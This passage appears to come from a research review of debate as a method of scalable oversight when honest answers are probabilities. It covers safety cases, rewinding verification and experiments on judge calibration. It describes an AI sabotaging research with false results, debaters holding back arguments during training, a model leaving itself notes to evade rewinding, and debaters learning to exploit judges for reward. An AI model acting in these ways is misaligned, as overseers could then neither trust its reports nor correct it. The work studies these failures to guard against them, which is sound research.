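Adding subclaims creates another problem. Suppose the trial succeeds if at least two of three independent conditions hold, such as patients taking the drug as directed. If each condition has a probability of about 0.64, the chance of success is about 0.7, and an error of 0.02 in all three probabilities moves it by nearly 0.03. When all three conditions are certain to hold, the same error moves it by about 0.001. So an argument can meet the stability condition when the answer is clear but fail it when the answer is uncertain.

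More evidence makes this worse. Suppose success requires a majority of 99 independent conditions to hold. Each condition would need a probability of about 0.53 for the chance of success to be 0.7, and an error of 0.02 in each would then move the conclusion by more than 0.1. If all 99 conditions were clearly true, the same errors would make practically no difference.

The last check must also be something the judge can settle. The debaters can show the judge a past trial's records, but not the new trial's result. The protocol can therefore verify facts about the past, such as how many similar drugs succeeded. How much we can infer from those facts about the new drug is a separate judgement, and someone has to turn it into a yes-or-no subclaim before the protocol can check it.

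### A safety case that depends on it

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They have prover-estimator debate in mind as the training method. Their argument has four main claims:

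1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. Near an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the fraction small.
4. The setting is one where that many mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second claim, if its assumptions hold. Buhl and colleagues assume that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, that the arguments are stable and that human judgements reward correct answers often enough. They note that when stability fails, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false one, which makes it less useful but not less safe. But if stability fails for a large share of the questions people care about, the protocol isn't much use.

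The first claim also assumes that the debaters don't hold back. A system might avoid trying a strong counterargument in training to keep training from reinforcing that counterargument. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her payoff hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't missing any good replies. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get reliable guarantees of this kind, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

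Uncertain questions make it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Suppose a fifth of the system's questions have an honest answer of 0.7, and it must answer "yes" or "no". If a mistake is an answer that turns out to be false, even a perfectly honest system will be wrong on 30% of these questions, which is 6% of all its answers. A developer who set the limit at 5% would reject it. Scoring the system's probabilities would avoid this, but the second claim would then have to be about how far off the probabilities are instead of how many answers are wrong. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, but many factual questions in research also have uncertain answers, such as whether an experiment will work.

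### Checking one model by rewinding it

Later theory has kept the requirement that small errors must not overturn the result. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues used this requirement to remove the need for a second debater. They object that debate assumes one of the two powerful models argues for the truth, when the problem is that we may not be able to trust either.

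Their method relies on the fact that a developer can save an AI model's state and restore it later. It checks a computation that looks up many facts, such as whether each of a list of past drugs succeeded:

1. The model works out its claimed answer to every lookup, together with the calculation that leads from these to the result.
2. The verifier, a much weaker program, tests a few random pieces of the calculation. The model has to write up its work in an error-correcting code, so a few pieces will probably reveal an error anywhere in it.
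3. The verifier picks a few lookups at random and checks the model's answers against the real source.

Before each question, the verifier rewinds the model to the moment it finished its work. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adjust its reply to fit them. This fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

The method works if changing a fraction ε of the lookups would not change the result. A model that reports a false result then has to give false answers to more than that fraction of the lookups, and the verifier will probably catch one after a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. In a test based on the 2018 digit classifier, the largest computation had about 67 million lookups. The verifier typically needed to check about 76 of them to have at most about a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. The verifier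 took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation.

Guan and colleagues' method doesn't need an honest opponent, and its guarantee holds however much computing power the model has. But the model has to carry out the entire computation, so the method doesn't help with arguments too large for anyone to write out. The lookups also need fixed answers, whereas in doubly-efficient debate different people can answer the same question differently.

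We can use the method to check a fact behind a probability, but more precise claims take more lookups to check. Suppose a model labels 140 of the 200 past drugs most like a new one as successes. The model's claim that at least 60% succeeded is false only if at least 21 of its labels are wrong. In that case, a verifier who looked up 38 drugs at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If the model instead claims that at least 69% succeeded, three wrong labels are enough to make the claim false, and the verifier would have to look up 157 drugs to have the same chance of finding one. Neither check would show whether the past drugs are a fair guide to the new one.

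## What have experiments with debates and stated probabilities shown?

The theory is much more developed than the experiments. Most debate experiments use questions with a known right answer, so they can test whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, but they seldom test what happens when the honest answer is a probability.

The OpenAI team of 2019 deliberately required each question to have one clearly right answer, and later experimenters have mostly done the same. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept only reading questions for which every careful reader had picked the official answer and called the question unambiguous. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses programming and logic problems because a computer can check the solutions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*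 (2026), which examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges, also focuses on debates with known answers.

Accuracy is easy to measure when the answer is known. But on questions whose honest answer is 0.7, even a perfect judge would be right only about 70% of the time, so accuracy would understate the judge's skill. To measure that skill better, the experimenters would have to collect probabilities, wait for the outcomes and score the probabilities against them.

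### Judges who stated probabilities

One early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), did collect probabilities. It used questions about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each. Every question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters had read the story and the judge hadn't, so in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

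A debate went as follows:

1. The judge stated a starting probability for each answer.
2. Two debaters, each with a randomly assigned answer to defend, wrote opening statements at the same time.
3. The judge replied with comments or questions and new probabilities, which the debaters could see.
4. The judge either asked for another round or stopped, which made the current probabilities final.

A statement could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could trust them.

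The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This is the log score with a small charge for length. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would get −1, and another round was worth having only if the judge expected it to add more than 0.05. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, and competed for places on a leaderboard of average scores. A ranking can tempt people to exaggerate, as forecasting contests do, although averaging over many debates weakens the temptation.

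Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. This scoring isn't zero-sum, and it discourages risk-taking. A debater gains 0.85 if the judge's probability for their answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but loses 2.32 if it falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

For comparison, the researchers ran sessions called consultancies, in which the judge talked to a single adviser. The adviser had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer and could write twice as much per round as a debater. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the debaters or the adviser.

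| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Judge's average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting the final judgements into bands ten points wide. Human debate did best on every measure. Its ten-point lead in accuracy over a human adviser is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, debate and an adviser did about equally well.

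In every setting except human debate, the average judge scored below −1 and, as Michael and colleagues point out, would have done better to flip a coin at the start. The penalty for length doesn't fully explain this. Sessions with a human adviser lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty lowered the score by at most 0.20, and without it the average would still have been −1.04 or lower. A calibrated judge who was right 74% of the time would have scored at least −0.83 before the penalty. These judges picked the right answer fairly often, but lost the benefit by being too confident when they were wrong.

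Debate reduced this overconfidence but did not remove it. Across all rounds, when judges' confidence was below 90%, those judging human debates were too cautious and those with a human adviser were too confident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in all four settings. Even in human debates, final judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Under the log score, a judge who is right 88% of the time averages −0.53 by stating a probability of 0.88 and −0.81 by stating 0.99.

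Some of the mistakes look easy to prevent. In a quarter of the wrongly decided debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In 46%, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question.

### Whose uncertainty did the judges report?

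The debaters in this experiment had read the story and usually knew the answer. A judge who said 0.8 was unsure because they had not read it. If 80% of such judgements were right, the judge was well calibrated, but the honest answer in the sense used here was the debaters' own credence, which was close to 1 or 0. The experiment therefore tested whether judges knew how much they had not learned from the debate. In the drug debate, however, even a judge who has learned everything should end at 0.7.

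Judges may also pick up habits from such questions that would mislead them elsewhere. Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. They didn't tell the judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. That makes sense when one of the debaters has to defend a false answer. In the drug debate neither does, so Bob's lie about a table may be almost no evidence about the drug. A judge who had learned from the stories might still move from 0.7 to 0.95 after catching him.

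Some of the story questions turned out to be uncertain. When the debaters rated the official answers afterwards, they called 10% of them completely arguable, and Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. On an arguable question, an honest reader of the story might also have said 50%. But the judge's score depended on the official answer, so the debate became an argument about what the question's author had in mind. If 10% of the questions were arguable, the human debates would include only about 15 of them, too few to test calibration on them separately.

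### Later evidence on human confidence

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and had both people and weaker models judge. Each judge picked an answer after three rounds, and the human judges also rated their confidence.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues report that people were better calibrated with debate than with an adviser. When they discarded judgements below a confidence cut-off, the remaining ones were more accurate with debate, whatever the cut-off. When the judge was a model, its accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as advisers became more persuasive. More persuasive debaters improved accuracy because persuasive skill helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. In the drug debate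 nobody has the true answer yet, so this result gives little reason to expect that more persuasive debaters would bring the judge closer to 0.7.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports Brier losses for human judges' confidence before and after they heard the arguments. Debate lowered the average loss from 0.272 to 0.231, while a single adviser raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.25, so the judges started slightly worse than that baseline. They ended slightly better than it after debate and much worse after hearing the adviser, when the judges who felt most sure were markedly overconfident.

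*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The design controls for judges who already know the answer and tracks changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often, and those who began with low confidence gained more from it. The link between confidence and accuracy doesn't show that the judges were calibrated, because a judge who is right 70% of the time when saying 99%, and 55% of the time when saying 90%, would also be right more often when more confident. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence of an effect.

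Debate hasn't always helped human judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports mostly negative findings from a 2024 experiment by Rein, in which language models debated computer code before judges who had never programmed.

### Models that pick a side

*Arbiters of Ambivalence*, by contrast, uses about 900 questions on which people disagree or the science is unsettled. Five models answered the questions directly and also judged debates between two copies of a model. The experimenters offered a neutral option in both roles because, in early trials, models usually took a side when they weren't offered one.

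On unsolved problems, such as whether parallel universes exist, all five models gave neutral answers less often as debate judges than when they answered directly. The share of neutral answers fell by 28 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, by 85 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and by amounts in between for the other three. But on puzzles about which of two events better explains a short story, two Llama models gave neutral answers more often as debate judges, by 15 and 49 points.

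The share of debates that ended in a tie depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, between 8% and 11% of debates were tied, whichever of the five models did the debating. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, between 62% and 65% were. This is worrying if the judge's answer is meant to reflect what the debaters know. The arguments may still have had an effect, though, because different debaters could have produced ties on different questions.

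A loss of neutrality is also not always a mistake. Studies of whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections have given mixed results, and the models tended to say "no" when asked. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.4 to "yes" might reasonably prefer "no" to a tie. We can't distinguish such a judge from a far too confident one in this study, because the judge could only choose one side, the other or a tie, and never gave a probability. The models are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier.

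One of its comparisons is relevant to averaging noisy verdicts. For three kinds of question, the experimenters compared the split in people's answers with the split in repeated votes by models that judged written answers without a debate. The more consistently a judge voted, the further its votes were from the split among people. If a judge with a credence of 0.7 votes "yes" every time, the average of its votes is 1, however many the developer collects.

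### Debaters who expect to win

Some proposed protocols require the debaters, too, to know how sure they should be. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model estimated its chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran 60 debates in each of four settings.

| Setting | Average after first speech | Average after last speech | Debates ending with both above 75% |
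|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, numbers visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

One side wins each debate and the other loses, so calibrated debaters' stated chances of winning must average 50%. Two calibrated debaters could occasionally both state more than 75%, because each gave its number after writing its latest speech and before reading the opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far in calling this a logical impossibility, but calibrated debaters couldn't average 83% over 60 debates.

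The prompt also told the models to think of the number as a bet in dollars. This could have inflated the number, since a gambler with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet maximizes average winnings by staking everything. The betting instruction probably isn't the main explanation, because models that were told their chance was 50% started at an average of 50.0%. People have a similar bias. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, although people's numbers varied much more than the models'.

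These numbers are the models' estimates of their own chances of winning, not their credences in the motions. Alice could put the drug's chance of success at 0.7 and her own chance of winning the debate at 0.9, and be overconfident only about the second. Policy motions also have no answer key, so the experiment couldn't check the models' beliefs about the subject. The overconfidence would still matter in protocols where debaters take risks on their own judgement. For example, a debater who expects to win every dispute would spend points on challenging claims too often, or bet against an opponent's probability without good reason. Training might correct this, since bad bets lose points, but Prasad and Nguyen tested models as their developers had released them.

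A developer could try to measure a language model's confidence without asking for it, by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or parts of words as it writes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) examined whether these probabilities reveal bad arguments. One agent, running on GPT-4o mini, argued for a score for a student's essay, and a second agent looked for faults in the argument. A separate model then rated each agent's reasoning from 1 to 3 on three criteria and flagged severe failures such as invented evidence.

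Given a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged argument, the word probabilities picked out the flagged one 80.4% of the time for the first agent and 63.4% for the critic. Guessing would get 50%. Both figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the best. They propose tests on mathematics and factual questions, but ran only the essay task. The judge gave ratings instead of probabilities, and the experiment didn't test calibration. A model can also be confident in its wording without being confident in the claim. For example, it can be almost certain that the next words should be "about 70%".

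### What judges' verdicts can show

Two experiments from 2026 use stronger models and measure the judge's performance carefully, but the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May, one model solves a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers score these labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

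Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the judge hear only the solver's defense. One of those gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. For the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

Success depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarizing them. In one of the failed pairs, the researchers found signs that the judge had checked the work itself in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the successful pairs, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals added almost nothing.

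When a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check the claim by working through that input. In the drug debate, the judge could confirm that many patients dropped out of an early trial, but it wouldn't know from that how far to lower its probability.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August) comes closer to using a probability. The judge reads Alice's solution to a mathematics problem and Bob's critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. This implements the 2018 suggestion to average noisy verdicts.

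Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only her solution and 77.3% when the developers rewarded her directly for matching the answer key. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened later in training. Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when Bob took part. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they do no better than chance. The coefficient doesn't test calibration, which would require, for example, that 75% of the solutions with six votes out of eight be correct.

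An early version of the experiment set no limit on the length of critiques. Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, even though the model could solve nearly two-thirds of them before training. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented Bob from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think that training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which Alice's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

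This problem is obvious when there is an answer key. But if Bob learned to push a judge from 0.7 to 0.3 on questions like the drug trial, a developer would need many outcomes to notice.

They also tried rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the verdict in the answer key. He improved only slowly, and they suggest the judge may have been "too noisy and stubborn". This fits the finding in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that the number of ties depended on the judge and hardly on the debaters.

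### Forecasts that later came true or didn't

In the most direct test, debaters would argue about a future event before a judge, and researchers would compare the judge's probability with a forecast made without the debate. Few experiments come close to this, but *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) does at least score probabilities against real outcomes. It used 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, on subjects such as geopolitics, economics and technology. The models had all finished training before the questions appeared, so they could not have memorized the results.

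Three models made separate forecasts. Each then read all three forecasts with the reasons behind them, criticized the reasoning and gave a new probability. Schneider and Schramm took the median of the three probabilities before and after this exchange. The table gives the average log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% on every question would give 0.693.

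| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

The groups of different models improved by about 0.02. That is roughly what a forecaster gains on average by saying 0.7 instead of 0.6 when the right probability is 0.7, so the improvement would be useful if real. The evidence for it is modest. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for multiple testing, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Results were similar with the Brier score, and the calibration curves showed no clear change in any group.

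Groups of copies didn't improve. This matters for debate because the 2018 design suggests using two copies of one system. Copies that have read the same files and miss the same things may learn little from each other. They could still teach a judge who knows less than they do, but this experiment had no judge. It also had no opposing sides or rewards for winning, and the instructions encouraged the models to combine their views, so it is better evidence about discussion than about debate.

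Schneider and Schramm's experiment also provides little evidence about whether models can pool what they know. In two of the groups, they gave each model different facts, in summaries of comments from Metaculus users. But the facts didn't significantly improve forecasts even before the exchange, so sharing them was unlikely to help. They cite more encouraging research on human experts, in which discussion improved calibration even when everyone had the same background material.

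The largest comparable exercise with people is a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 subject experts worked through four stages of discussion. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The reward for arguments resembles rewarding debaters for each argument according to how much it improves the judge's Brier score.

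By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these 38 overall. This doesn't show whether the arguments helped, because both groups took part in the discussions. Testing that would require similar people to forecast the same questions without the discussions.

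Another aim, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the same institute, was to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. They largely couldn't when the question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The experts gave much higher probabilities than the superforecasters, and months of argument with rewards for persuasion didn't bring the two groups together. There is no outcome to show which group should have changed its estimates.
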